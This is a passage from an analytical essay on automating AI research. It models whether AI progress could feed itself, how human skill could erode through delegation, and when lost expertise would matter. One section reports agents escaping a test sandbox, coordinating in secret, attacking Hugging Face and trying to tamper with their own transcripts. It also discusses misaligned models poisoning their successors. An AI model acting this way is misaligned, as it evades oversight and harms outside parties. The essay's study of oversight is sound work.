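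Nobody will be able to judge the results for some years. Coding agents came into wide use only in 2025, so students who have used them since the start of a five-year doctorate will not finish until about 2030.

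## Which feedback loops could follow?

Handing research to AI could set off two feedback loops. In the acceleration loop, better AI does more of the research, which produces still better AI. In the erosion loop, people who delegate their work get less practice and lose skill, so they delegate more. The loops could run at the same time, and each affects the other.

### When AI progress feeds itself

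Most models of the acceleration loop use an equation that the economist Charles Jones developed for technology in general. Let *A* be the level of AI software, measured for example by how little computing power it needs to do a given task, and let *L* be the amount of research labour. Software then improves at the proportional rate

$$g = c\,L^{\lambda}A^{-\beta}$$

where *c* is a constant. The exponent *λ* determines how much extra labour speeds up progress. It is below 1 if researchers get in each other's way or duplicate each other's work. The exponent *β* determines how quickly advances get harder to find. Their ratio, *r* = *λ*/*β*, is the returns to research effort.

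If people do all the research and their number stays the same, *g* falls as *A* rises, because they find the easy improvements first. If AI can do all the research, better software also supplies more labour. Software that needs half the computing power can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. *L* then grows in proportion to *A*, and the equation becomes

$$g \propto A^{\lambda-\beta}$$

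Progress speeds up if *λ* is greater than *β*, that is, if *r* is greater than 1. If *r* is less than 1, AI still helps, but progress gradually slows.

Suppose *β* is 0.5 and *λ* is 0.75, so *r* is 1.5. When AI supplies the labour, a tenfold rise in *A* multiplies the growth rate by 10 to the power of 0.25, or about 1.8. With a fixed number of human researchers, the same rise multiplies it by 10 to the power of −0.5, or about 0.3.

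The AI workforce could be very large. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens a day, and that a model uses about 500,000 tokens to do a day of research. That would be enough for 20 million AI researchers, though the true number could be ten times higher or lower. The estimate assumes that an expert-level model would cost no more to run than today's models.

### How large is r?

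Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments*, estimated *r* for three areas of AI by comparing growth in the number of published papers with improvements in software. Their central estimates run from 1.2 to 1.9. The highest is for language models, with a 90% range of 1.07 to 3.21. The ranges for computer vision (0.73 to 2.09) and reinforcement learning (0.38 to 2.71) include values below 1.

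Chan and colleagues averaged these results to estimate how fast progress could become, and got a *λ* of 1.40 and a *β* of 1.01. With these values, each doubling of *A* would take about 76% as long as the one before. If the first took 4.5 months, nine doublings would take about 17 months. Progress would then be ten times as fast as at the start, so a year's worth of progress at today's pace would take five weeks. The 17 months begin only once AI can do all the research, and the calculation assumes that nothing else slows progress.

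A *λ* of 1.40 is suspiciously high. It implies that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, although duplicated work should make it less than twice as fast. But correcting this doesn't change the timescale much. If *λ* is 1 and *r* stays the same, reaching a tenfold pace takes about 23 months instead of 17.

A bigger problem is that *r* is hard to estimate. Counting papers on language models misses ideas from elsewhere, such as the Transformer's residual connections, which came from computer vision. Researchers' compute also grew rapidly during the years the data cover, and some of their discoveries may have depended on it. Chan and colleagues say this would make the estimates too high. But most estimates leave out improvements in post-training, which could make them too low.

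Ho and Whitfill also used a different measure, based on OpenAI's spending on compute and its staff numbers from 2022 to 2025. By their figures, research inputs grew about 3.2-fold each year while software efficiency tripled, which puts *r* at about 0.96. A small error in either growth rate could put *r* above 1.

### Compute, data and time

AI researchers would still need compute for experiments to test their ideas. Ho and Whitfill estimate that about two-thirds of research spending goes on compute and one-third on people. If each input matters in proportion to its share of spending, and compute stays fixed, *λ* is a third as large. In the example above, it falls from 0.75 to 0.25, which is less than *β*, so a tenfold rise in *A* cuts the growth rate to 56% of its old level. The same adjustment brings all of Ho and Whitfill's central estimates of *r* below 1.

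The result depends heavily on the exponent for labour, which nobody has measured well. A rule of thumb that Kwa borrowed from Greenblatt puts the exponent at 0.55 instead of one-third. That would lower the estimate for language models from 1.89 to 1.04, just high enough for the loop to sustain itself.

Both calculations assume that extra labour can partly make up for a lack of compute. But *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) shows that if the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute (*σ* again) is below 1, even unlimited labour can raise research output only up to a limit. The acceleration then ends, unless each advance makes the next one easier to find. In that case, a fixed number of human researchers could have produced an acceleration without AI.

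But a loop that can't sustain itself could still speed up research enormously. If labour and compute have equal weight and compute stays fixed, then unlimited labour multiplies research output by

$$2^{\sigma/(1-\sigma)}$$

| Elasticity of substitution (*σ*) | Most that unlimited labour can multiply output |
|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.26 times |
| 0.5 | 2 times |
| 0.83 | 29.5 times |

The top row uses the elasticity that Demirer and colleagues estimated for the stages of software production. The bottom row is close to an example in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, in which unlimited AI labour makes software progress about 30 times as fast. How tight the compute bottleneck is therefore matters more than whether there is one.

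Chan and colleagues say the limited data rule out a self-sustaining acceleration if experiments have to grow in step with the largest training runs. Researchers might avoid the need for such large experiments by learning to predict how a large model will behave from small ones. The SmolLM3 team found its seed bug with a smaller model, but some improvements only become apparent at full size. More efficient software makes a given experiment cheaper, but it also lets developers train larger frontier models for the same money, so a realistic experiment may cost as much as before.

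Data could also run short. On current trends, internet text will grow too slowly after 2028 to support even today's pace of progress. Models can instead learn from their own attempts where a computer can check the results, as it can in much of AI research. A shortage of text may therefore slow AI research less than it slows biology.

Frontier training runs can also take three months or more. If research moved ten times as fast as it does today, a three-month run would span two and a half years of progress at the current pace, and the model could be out of date before it was finished. Developers could instead keep improving an existing model through post-training, or shorten the run with more efficient methods. Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how far either approach can go.

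### Work that only people can do

The basic model also assumes that enough weak researchers can replace a strong one. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) objects that enough first-year computer science students could then do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. His alternative divides research into many tasks, some of which only people can do. AI can improve by learning to do more of the tasks, which he calls capability, or by doing the same tasks with less compute, which he calls efficiency.

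For the acceleration to sustain itself, AI must both become more efficient and learn new tasks. If it only becomes more efficient, the tasks left to people limit overall progress, as Amdahl's law suggests. If it only learns new tasks, a fixed stock of chips has to cover more and more work. Each kind of improvement therefore has its own version of *r*, and both have to exceed 1.

For efficiency, Tadepalli divides the yearly growth in output per unit of compute by the yearly growth in research staff:

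$$r_E = \frac{0.92}{0.86} \approx 1.07$$

He derives his capability estimate of 3.45 from METR's time horizons and an assumption about how research work divides into short and long tasks. Under that assumption, each time the horizon doubles, AI becomes able to do 60% of the work that only people could do before.

Both estimates are very uncertain, with 95% ranges of 0.45 to 2.52 for efficiency and 0.60 to 8.22 for capability. When Tadepalli drew values at random from the plausible range of each input, both returns exceeded 1 in 49% of the draws. He warns that this isn't the probability of an acceleration, because it depends on how he chose the ranges and the model leaves out the compute needed for experiments. Efficiency had the lower return in 80% of draws, and knowing its true rate of growth would resolve 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome.

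The capability estimate is probably too high for research as a whole. It assumes that only length makes a task hard, and METR's tasks mostly have clear goals. A model might complete a month-long programming project and still fail at a five-minute decision about which of two projects is worth doing. If people still have to make such decisions for a long time, capability could be the tighter limit.

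### How strong is the loop now?

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) calculate how much AI would have to raise research productivity to keep its own progress from slowing. They measure AI's capabilities in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. With training compute fixed, gaining one point requires algorithms that are about 15% more efficient. If *r* is about 1, as they assume, finding those improvements takes about 15% more research effort. So each point has to make research at least 15% more productive, or the next point will take longer than the last.

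One estimate, based on the speed-ups that engineers report, is that each point has raised research productivity by about 9% since coding agents appeared. Over ten points, that would make research about 2.4 times as productive, but it would have to be 4 times as productive just to keep up the pace of progress. The loop therefore doesn't seem to sustain itself yet. This is compatible with the faster progress METR found at Anthropic, since the company's compute and staff were growing too.

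The 9% could easily be wrong. Engineers may overestimate how much AI helps them, which would make the figure too high, but Cunningham and colleagues also say the benefit per point has been rising. In a note for METR (2026), two of them call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

They also describe how an acceleration could begin and then run out. By Amdahl's law, if AI can improve only the parts of training that use half the compute, training can become at most twice as efficient. Some parts also have a natural limit. For example, code that already gets 50% of the possible performance from a chip can become at most twice as fast. AI may help most with this kind of work, because a faster program is easy to recognise. Progress could therefore come in spurts, each ending when the remaining work is hard to automate.

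AI could also get much better at AI research without getting much better at other things. For example, a model could become very good at making training code faster while its medical advice hardly improved. AI research would then accelerate, but people outside the laboratories might notice little difference.

Revenue could keep the loop going where software improvements alone would not. Better models bring in more revenue, which pays for the chips and data needed to train still better models. This would ease the compute limit, but it takes longer than improving software because companies have to build factories and data centres.

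### When skill loss feeds itself

The erosion loop is easier to describe than to measure. Let *S* be a person's skill, where 1 is the skill of someone who does all the work by hand. Let *a* be the share of the work they delegate, and *δ* the rate at which skill adjusts to practice. A simple model is

$$\frac{dS}{dt} = \delta\,(1 - a - S)$$

Skill moves towards 1 − *a*, the share of the work the person still does. Someone who starts with a skill of 1 and delegates 80% of their work will eventually fall to 0.2. If *δ* is 0.2 a year, their skill after *t* years is

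$$S = 0.2 + 0.8\,e^{-0.2t}$$

which comes to about 0.64 after three years. These numbers are invented. No experiment has measured *δ* for research skill, and an engineer who has delegated 80% of their work might lose much less than this, or lose it much more slowly.

With a fixed *a*, skill falls and then settles. It becomes a loop if people delegate more as they get worse at the work. Suppose an engineer delegates 40% at first, and each fall of 0.1 in skill adds another 5 percentage points:

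$$a = 0.4 + 0.5\,(1 - S)$$

Without the second term, skill would settle at 0.6. With it, the engineer ends up delegating 80%, and skill settles at 0.2. Skill declines slowly, to about 0.79 after three years and 0.49 after ten. If each 0.1 fall in skill added 6 percentage points to delegation instead of 5, the engineer would end up delegating everything and skill would approach zero. A small difference in habits can therefore greatly change the outcome, though only after many years.

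Anything that keeps *a* from rising stops the loop. An engineer might keep writing code because they enjoy it, or because their agents fail often enough that they have to do some of the work. Skilled people would also become scarcer, so employers might pay them more, which would give others a reason to practise. The equation also assumes that people learn nothing from the work they delegate. The trials in which AI improved learning suggest that this assumption is too pessimistic, at least for people who use AI to get explanations.

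*Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (2026) describes a fuller version of this loop. In its model, people learn from their mistakes when they do a task themselves and drift towards a default level of skill when they don't. They also compare their own results with the AI's and shift work towards whichever does better. Even someone whose skill was holding steady would delegate more if the AI kept improving, and would then start to lose skill because they got less practice.

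In *Managing the Human Fallback* (2026), skill rises if people are involved in enough of the work and falls if they aren't. How much they can learn depends on how reliable the AI is. If it never works, they have no good output to learn from, and if it never fails, they have no reason to practise. Let *π* be the chance that the AI works. Even a fully involved worker can close at most this share of the gap between their own skill and the AI's in each period:

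$$\varphi\,\pi(1-\pi)$$

where *φ* is a constant for how fast people learn. The share is largest when the AI works half the time. At 99% reliability it is about 25 times smaller, so involving people in the work would no longer teach them much. However, the model assumes that workers who are already as good as the AI keep their skill without practice, which seems too optimistic.

### When a whole community learns less

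Skill loss can also spread between people, because people learn from what others have worked out. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) models a community in which every decision needs two kinds of knowledge. General knowledge, such as how a type of neural network behaves, is useful to everyone. Context-specific knowledge, such as why someone's own training run crashed, concerns one person's problem.

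Someone who investigates the crash learns how to fix their own run and may also learn a general lesson, but most of the benefit of that lesson goes to other people. In the model, AI agents supply only the context-specific answer. Each person is better off accepting it and making less effort, but the community then gains fewer general lessons. General knowledge also goes out of date, so it shrinks unless people keep adding to it. As it shrinks, individual effort becomes less useful, so people make even less effort.

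The long-run result depends on how strongly people respond to a change in the reward for effort. Economists call this the elasticity of effort, *ε*. When the stock of general knowledge *X* is small, the effort needed to maintain it and the effort people actually make are roughly

$$\text{needed} \propto X^{2} \qquad \text{made} \propto X^{\varepsilon/2}$$

If *X* halves, the effort needed falls to a quarter of its earlier level. Knowledge then recovers if the elasticity is below 4 and keeps shrinking if it is above 4. For example, the effort people make falls by half with an elasticity of 2, which is more than is needed, but to an eighth with an elasticity of 6, which is less than is needed.

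Below 4, more accurate AI reduces the stock of general knowledge, but a community that starts with some doesn't lose all of it at any fixed level of AI accuracy. Above 4, a community that starts with too little general knowledge loses all of it. Once the AI's accuracy passes a threshold, every community does, and the change can be sudden because the stable high-knowledge outcome disappears.

People's long-run welfare rises at first as AI gets more accurate, then falls. By contrast, sharing general knowledge more widely always improves welfare. It also raises the accuracy at which collapse becomes inevitable, but slowly. In very large communities, doubling that threshold requires roughly squaring the number of people who share knowledge.

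An elasticity above 4 would be a very strong response, since people would cut their effort by more than a third if the reward for it fell by 10%. *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (2026) notes that nobody has measured this elasticity, although the possibility of collapse depends on it. It also cites a 25% decline in public knowledge sharing on Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions. The decline fits the model's mechanism, but it doesn't show that programmers know less, because they may be learning the same things elsewhere.

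The critique's other main objection, which is more serious for AI research, is that the basic model assumes AI produces no general knowledge. But agents in the weak-to-strong study found a training method that worked on new datasets, and AI has proved famous conjectures. When Acemoglu and colleagues extend the model so that AI produces its own data, some general knowledge survives a collapse, but people still contribute less than they would without AI. How bad that is depends on whether people can understand and use what the AI has found.

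The model also supports a drastic remedy, which the MIT Stone Center, the paper's publisher, describes as a temporary moratorium on agentic AI while knowledge recovers, followed by a permanent cap on the AI's accuracy. *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* calls this politically infeasible and favours better ways of pooling knowledge that people have checked. Sharing more knowledge helps whatever the elasticity is, but the case for a cap is weak while the elasticity is unknown.

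### Who teaches the next generation?

The number of juniors may matter less than who trains them. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2025) models workers who are novices for the first half of their careers and experts for the second. Each novice works for one expert and becomes exactly as skilled as that expert. The best experts train several novices each, so their methods spread and the economy grows.

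Suppose an expert with a skill of 10 has four novices. Automation takes over half of the routine work, so the expert keeps only two of them, and the other two go to an expert with a skill of 6 who previously couldn't afford to hire anyone. Everyone still has a job, and output rises at once because machines do the routine work better and another expert is now producing. But the four novices will end up with an average skill of 8 instead of 10, and they will pass that lower skill on to their own novices.

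The novices would be willing to pay to stay with the better expert, since it would raise their future earnings. But they have no savings, and they can't borrow against skills they don't have yet. They can offer only cheap labour, which automation has made less valuable. The expert therefore lets them go, even when keeping them would raise everyone's combined future income.

The effect can reverse if automation also saves experts time. If the first expert used to run one project with four novices and can now run three projects with two novices on each, they train six people instead of four, and good methods spread faster. Ide thinks the early evidence fits the harmful case better, but admits that nobody has tracked where displaced juniors go. The model does not include the possibility that novices learn from AI, and it assumes that they end up exactly as good as their mentors, which is rare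 in practice.

If Ide is right, employment figures could miss much of the damage. A graduate who would once have joined a frontier laboratory might find work at an ordinary software company, and payroll data would show a junior job in both cases. Researchers would need to know who the graduate worked with to detect the problem.

Two other models focus on the practice novices get. In *The Capability Transfer* (2026), juniors become senior only by doing work that AI can't yet be trusted with. They get less of this practice when they delegate more, and when AI improves, because less of that work is left. In this model, the only way to produce senior staff is to give juniors some of the hardest work without AI and accept that they will do it less well. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) similarly treats experience as a stock that shrinks without routine practice, but in its model AI simulations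 can replace some of the practice that AI takes away.

All of these models assume that people learn by doing the work, and their results follow from that assumption. They don't estimate how much skill AI researchers will lose. They are useful mainly for identifying which facts would matter, such as how strongly people respond to the reward for effort and whether juniors still work with the best researchers.

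### When both loops run at once

If people lose skill while they still do part of the research, the acceleration loop slows. Suppose AI does 80% of the work instantly. The remaining 20% takes people 20% of the original time, so research runs 5 times as fast. If people have become less skilled and take 50% longer on their part, it takes 30% of the original time, and research runs about 3.3 times as fast.

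If AI did its part instantly, the speed-up would shrink by the same third however small the human share was, because people's work would take up all the remaining time. In practice AI also takes time, and the table assumes that it does its part 20 times faster than people did.

| Share of work left to people | Speed-up with skill intact | Speed-up if people take half as long again | Speed-up lost |
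|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4.2 times | 2.9 times | 29% |
| 5% | 10.3 times | 8.2 times | 20% |
| 1% | 16.8 times | 15.5 times | 8% |
| 0% | 20 times | 20 times | 0% |

As the human share approaches zero, human skill stops affecting the speed of research. A company in the first row has a commercial reason to keep its researchers skilled that a company in the last row lacks.

The effect of skill loss also depends on timing. If AI could already do all the research and progress followed Chan and colleagues' estimate, research would be ten times as fast after about 17 months. By then, an engineer who delegates 80% of their work would still have a skill of about 0.8 in the simple erosion model, so skill loss would be too slow to prevent the acceleration. It would slow research most if AI took over most of the work and then stopped improving for a decade, leaving people to do the hardest part with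 less and less practice.

Slower progress could also limit the damage to skill. If weaker human work delays the next model, people keep practising the tasks it would have taken over. Faster progress gives AI more of the work and makes existing knowledge go out of date sooner. In Acemoglu and colleagues' model, the speed at which the world changes sets an upper limit on the stock of general knowledge. An engineer who practises every day could still lose track of a system that agents redesign every week.

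People may still have to check research that they no longer help to produce. *Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection* (2026) argues that if fewer juniors gain deep experience, fewer people will be able to evaluate AI's work, and each check will eventually cost more. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) warns that people could lose the ability to judge the results of tasks they can still delegate. A company could not detect this loss from its research speed, because undetected faulty work looks the same as finished work.

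## When would lost human skill matter, and what could preserve it?

People who grew up with calculators are probably worse at long division than their grandparents were, and hardly anyone minds. If AI takes over debugging and experiment design the way calculators took over arithmetic, losing those skills may not matter either.

Losing skill at arithmetic matters little because a calculator does the whole task, can't be switched off by its supplier, almost never gives a wrong answer, and doesn't influence which sums people want to do. Automated AI research could differ in each respect. Progress could stall before models gain research judgment. A government or company could cut off access to models. Models could make mistakes that only skilled people would catch, and people might want to choose the direction of research themselves.

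If models gained judgment after all, the calculator reply would answer the worry about a stall, because people would have nothing left to finish. It partly answers the worry about access, since a company can switch suppliers or keep its own copy of an open model. It doesn't answer the worry about mistakes while models still make them and can't reliably catch them. It also can't answer the last worry, about who chooses, because people may want to make the choices themselves even if a model would choose better.

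An obsolete skill can also help people learn the next one. In *A Beginner's Guide on How to Autoformalize Mathematics in Lean*, Liehr, Muñoz-Lahoz and Taylor describe the workflows they had to design in early 2026 to make AI translate their papers into computer-checkable code. By November, newer models had made most of those workflows unnecessary, but the three researchers say that learning how the process worked made them much better at adapting to later tools.

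### If AI stops short of research judgment

Suppose models become excellent at running experiments but stay poor at choosing them. People would still have to choose, but with less of the hands-on practice that may have taught earlier researchers how. If companies had also stopped training beginners, the shortage of experienced researchers would take years to appear and years to fix. For example, if 10% of experienced researchers left the field each year and nobody trained replacements for five years, 59% would remain. If training then resumed and took five years, 35% would remain by the time the first replacements were ready.

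A stall would also make recovery easier. Methods would change more slowly, so what people learned would stay useful for longer, and employers would have a reason to train beginners again. The result would probably be a long shortage of experts, unless so many had left that nobody could teach.

Recent predictions that AI progress would stall have been inaccurate. According to Zador's *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, the mathematician Terence Tao said on a podcast in October 2026 that the Riemann hypothesis was still out of AI's reach and that people and AI might make more progress on it together around 2050. Levent Alpöge and Claude proved it five weeks later.

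The proof is weaker evidence that models are gaining research judgment. Zador notes that, as far as mathematicians can yet tell, it needed no new kind of mathematics, and compares Claude's approach to how the chess computer Deep Blue searched through moves. An expert also guided Claude. According to a Quanta report summarised in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026), Alpöge worked with Claude for months, whereas most of OpenAI's October results came from a single prompt. So models can sometimes do without expert guidance, but in both cases people had already decided which problems mattered.

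### If access is cut

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on 1 July. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) argues that the government now has a licensing system in practice, so a similar withdrawal could happen.

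Nobody appears to have published a measurement of what happened to the work of people who relied on those models. On METR's fixed research task, people with Fable 5 worked 1.8 times as fast as people with the older Opus 4.6. If users fell back on an older model and slowed down by the same factor, a rough estimate is that they did about ten and a half days' worth of their usual work in the 19 days. They could have recovered some of the loss by saving their hardest tasks for July.

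The withdrawal was a poor test of unaided skill because people fell back on an older model, which is very different from working without AI. Even in a complete outage, most of the loss would come from losing the AI. If AI increases output fourfold, as Anthropic's researchers estimated in March, a researcher with intact skills would produce 25% of their usual output without it. One who had lost a fifth of their skill would produce 20%. That gap would matter more in a long outage, when people had to maintain and repair systems that agents had built. The accountants who had forgotten their procedures were in roughly that position when their firm dropped its software.

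Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI paused some training after its agents broke out of a testing environment and attacked Hugging Face. On 20 July, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, the company shut down the service that ran code during training, then restored it with much tighter restrictions. Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for deployment stopped for two weeks.

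Training compute fell sharply while teams rebuilt their workflows. Until 6 August, most of the compute used for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models went to testing the new safeguards. When OpenAI restricted Astra further on 7 August, researchers moved to other models so easily that total reinforcement learning compute fell by only about 2% in the following week, based on the company's percentages.

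These researchers lost a model to study, and OpenAI doesn't say whether they also lost the agents that help them work. But the July shutdown points to a more worrying kind of outage than the one in June. If a company suspects its agents of breaking into its systems, it can't safely have those agents repair the systems unless someone can check the repairs. It might have to restrict its agents just when its debugging is most difficult.

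### If models make mistakes that only experts would catch

In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan and colleagues argue that people who take less part in AI research could lose both the opportunities and the expertise to find and fix problems. The opportunities would probably go first. An engineer who stops reading the logs of a training run can't notice a strange number in them, and after some years might not recognise it as strange even when looking at the logs.

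A missed problem could also spread to the next model, because agents help build it. Chan and colleagues warn that a misaligned model, one whose aims differ from what its developers intended, could "poison" the development of its successors. People would then oversee a more capable model with less understanding of how it was built.

This argument depends on whether AI can do the checking instead. Chan and colleagues say nobody yet knows how to use AI reliably for oversight, and that recent models have become harder to oversee. In the Hugging Face incident, about 1,200 agents were supposed to take hacking tests in isolation. They coordinated over a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission and tried to tamper with their own transcripts. The attempted tampering weakens the hope, raised in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, that agents' detailed logs will make their work easier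 to audit than people's.

There is also good evidence that AI can help people find mistakes. On the day Alpöge released his proof, another mathematician posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page proof of the same hypothesis, which was written without AI. About ninety people and their coding agents translated it into Lean. They found 293 statements that were false as printed and showed that the whole argument rested on a step equivalent to the hypothesis itself (McBurnett, 2026, *After the heroes*). Journal referees might have needed months or years to do this.

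Even in mathematics, a computer can't do all the checking. OpenAI's October release contained 722 papers, about 45% of them with some Lean code, according to Xena's blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). OpenAI has since retracted three of the papers without Lean code because of a sign error. Other errors may remain, since many of the papers have probably had few careful readers.

Torres summarises four checks that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard listed for papers with Lean code. The code must compile, it must prove the theorem it claims to prove, it must not exploit a bug in Lean, and the theorem must mean the same in Lean as in ordinary mathematical language. Software can do most of this, but someone has to know what the theorem is supposed to mean. Liehr and colleagues therefore expect reading Lean to become a more useful skill, even as AI takes over writing it.

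AI research has no equivalent of the proof checker Lean. SmolLM3's logs looked fine for two days while the seed bug was ruining the run. A benchmark can be as misleading as a badly stated theorem if it doesn't measure what researchers care about, and METR found models weak at designing evaluations. Of the four conditions, this one has the strongest evidence that it already holds. It could stop holding if AI reviewers became reliable, but someone would need the skill to verify their reliability.

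### A proof that people are still learning to explain

The correctness of Alpöge's proof is not in doubt. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) of the University of Waterloo compiled all 175,187 files and confirmed that the theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. A second checking program, written independently of Lean's own, also found no errors. The organisations behind Lean and its mathematical library said they had "full confidence" in the proof.

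Understanding the proof is harder. Buzzard said, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true". Alpöge released no readable paper with the code, and he said a written version ran to about 60,000 pages, according to Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*. He also said he had not yet mastered much of the mathematics surrounding the argument.

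People can already explain the outline of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the claim that certain zeros of a function closely tied to the primes all lie on one line. Bartosz Naskręcki's illustrated guide, *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), divides the proof into three steps. The first puts an upper limit on certain sums over the primes. The second shows that a zero to the right of the line would break this limit. The third uses a known symmetry to rule out zeros to the left as well.

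The last two steps are well understood, so the difficulty is in the limit. Rubinstein wrote a 265-page guide with the help of Claude, Codex and Gemini, aiming to make it readable for a number theorist. The 22 November draft reduces the limit to thirteen statements in classical terms and proves none of them outright. A reader can learn from it why the hypothesis follows from those statements, but still has to rely on Lean for the statements themselves.

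The explanations are improving quickly. On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines, less than a two-hundredth as long as the original. Rubinstein has outlined this shorter proof in 45 pages, and another mathematician has written a 73-page account that marks the steps accepted on trust. On 1 December hundreds of people crowded into a Cambridge lecture theatre to hear the mathematician Jack Thorne talk about the proof, according to Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson still expects that distilling the ideas will take years.

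De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a proof should be intelligible and shareable as well as correct. A mathematician can in principle work through an ordinary proof alone and see why each step holds, but a reader who can't follow a proof written in code has to trust the people and programs that checked it. They seem right about what mathematicians want from a proof, but "empty" goes too far, because the code settles whether the Riemann hypothesis is true and gives people something to explain.

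A lack of human understanding also might not slow mathematics down if AI can build on a proof that people can't yet explain. Within ten days, the company Axiom had extended the proof's method to a more general form of the hypothesis, although that result still depends on three published theorems that nobody has yet formalized in Lean.

The people now explaining the proof learned number theory before AI could do research in it. They know which steps are routine and which are surprising, and can ask Claude about the surprising ones. The episode is encouraging about what experts can do with AI today, but it provides little evidence about whether people who learned the subject with AI agents could do the same in twenty years.

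### If people want to choose the direction

Government ministers already choose between research programmes they couldn't carry out themselves. They can ask several scientists for advice, compare their reasons and notice disagreements. People could direct AI research in a similar way, with models as advisers. But models from a few companies might all miss the same things, and a minister with no human experts to consult would have trouble noticing.

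Choosing well also means noticing when a measure of progress no longer tracks what people wanted. Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the Age of AI*, points out that the goals of mathematics used to advance together. Mathematicians who solved a hard problem usually also developed new techniques, trained students and came to understand the subject better, so the number of solved problems was a reasonable guide to progress on the other goals. An AI system can solve a problem without advancing any of those other goals, and someone who doesn't know the field might see only that the number of solved problems is rising.

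The people who still set OpenAI's research priorities could keep that authority after losing the knowledge to use it well. They couldn't tell from rising benchmark scores alone whether the company's models were becoming more useful or safer. Authority could also become more concentrated, since a company with far fewer researchers would have fewer people able to object to its leaders' decisions.

Some people may not mind leaving these choices to AI, particularly if it brings them cures and cheaper goods. But Tao's list of goals includes training the next generation and letting them guide the subject. For anyone who shares that goal, better AI doesn't remove the need for skilled people. This is the only one of the four conditions that could last indefinitely.

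### Using AI to explain its work

Experiments described earlier suggest that people learn more when they ask AI to explain things than when they ask only for answers, though in most of them participants chose how to use it. Asking for explanations also fits easily into ordinary work. On a social network, the mathematician theHigherGeometer (2026) quotes a complaint that OpenAI's October papers were hard to read even for experts. Someone had asked Claude for a better-written proof of the Unique Games Conjecture and got one, so OpenAI could presumably have done the same.

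Tao worries that AI often dwells on trivial steps and hurries through new ones, though this will probably improve. He also worries about explanations that are too smooth. When a person writes up a proof, an apologetic remark or an unusually careful lemma shows readers where the author struggled and where to slow down. Tao learned how the mathematician Jean Bourgain thought by working through his difficult papers, and polished versions might have been easier to read but taught him less.

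That is one expert's recollection, but it fits Shen and Tamkin's finding that people without AI ran into more errors and did better on the quiz, especially at debugging. A sensible compromise would be for people to attempt a diagnosis first and then ask the agent for an explanation. This takes longer whenever the agent could have fixed the problem at once, so a company might reserve it for failures that people are likely to learn from.

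### Practising without AI

Airlines have dealt for decades with the risk that automation erodes pilots' skills. In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration encouraged them to give pilots more chances to fly by hand. But flying by hand may not preserve the skills most at risk. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation. They mostly controlled the aircraft well, even when they said they rarely practised doing so. They had more trouble tracking their position without a map display, working out the next navigation step and recognising failed instruments. Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was flying tended to do worse on these mental tasks.

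The study was small and didn't test a practice programme, so it can't show that practice works. It does suggest that diagnosing an old failure without AI would be more useful practice for an engineer than typing code by hand, which may be the skill that needs practice least, because diagnosis is closer to what the pilots found hard. The Polish colonoscopy study is another reason for caution, because the doctors found fewer adenomas without AI even though they were still doing many examinations without it. If AI caused the drop, some practice was not enough to prevent it.

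The cost of practice is easier to estimate than the benefit. If people spend a share *d* of their time working without AI, and AI normally multiplies their output by *U*, they lose this share of their output:

$$d\left(1 - \frac{1}{U}\right)$$

If people practise for one working day a month, *d* is about 4.8%. With an uplift of 4, the loss is 3.6%. Under Greenblatt's rule of thumb for labour and compute, research would slow by about 2%, or roughly a week a year. It might slow by less, because agents could keep running experiments while people practised. A company with a three-month lead could continue this for more than a decade before the practice alone used up its lead.

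Getting people to practice without AI may be harder than paying for it. Many developers refused to join METR's trial, or withheld tasks from it, because they didn't want to work without AI. Companies would probably have to schedule the practice and make sure staff didn't fall behind on their own projects.

### Keeping some work for beginners

Companies could reserve some tasks for beginners even when agents would do them faster. This would directly address the missing apprenticeship, but there is almost no evidence on how well it works. *The Capability Transfer* supports the idea with a model rather than data. A company could test it by randomly assigning new staff either to do certain tasks themselves or to hand them to agents, then comparing how well each group diagnoses an unfamiliar failure two years later.

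In the earlier hiring example, a company lost $50,000 on a beginner whose tasks an agent could do. That is about a third of what the median OpenAI researcher's model use would cost over a year at API prices. Large AI companies could afford to train many beginners at that cost, but each would still do better by hiring people its competitors had trained. Public funding or an agreement between companies could spread the cost. Universities are a natural place for protected work because a doctorate is supposed to train people, although supervisors would have to accept fewer papers.

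### Rewarding people for understanding

Some mathematicians want their field to give less credit for being first and more for explaining results. Tao thinks the most valuable stage in a result's development is the slowest one, when people find the right proof and work the result into the textbooks. At a Royal Society meeting in November, Ben Green said there could be a golden age of mathematics but that "much of what we value is under threat", according to Plus Maths' *The end of human mathematics or AI golden age?*.

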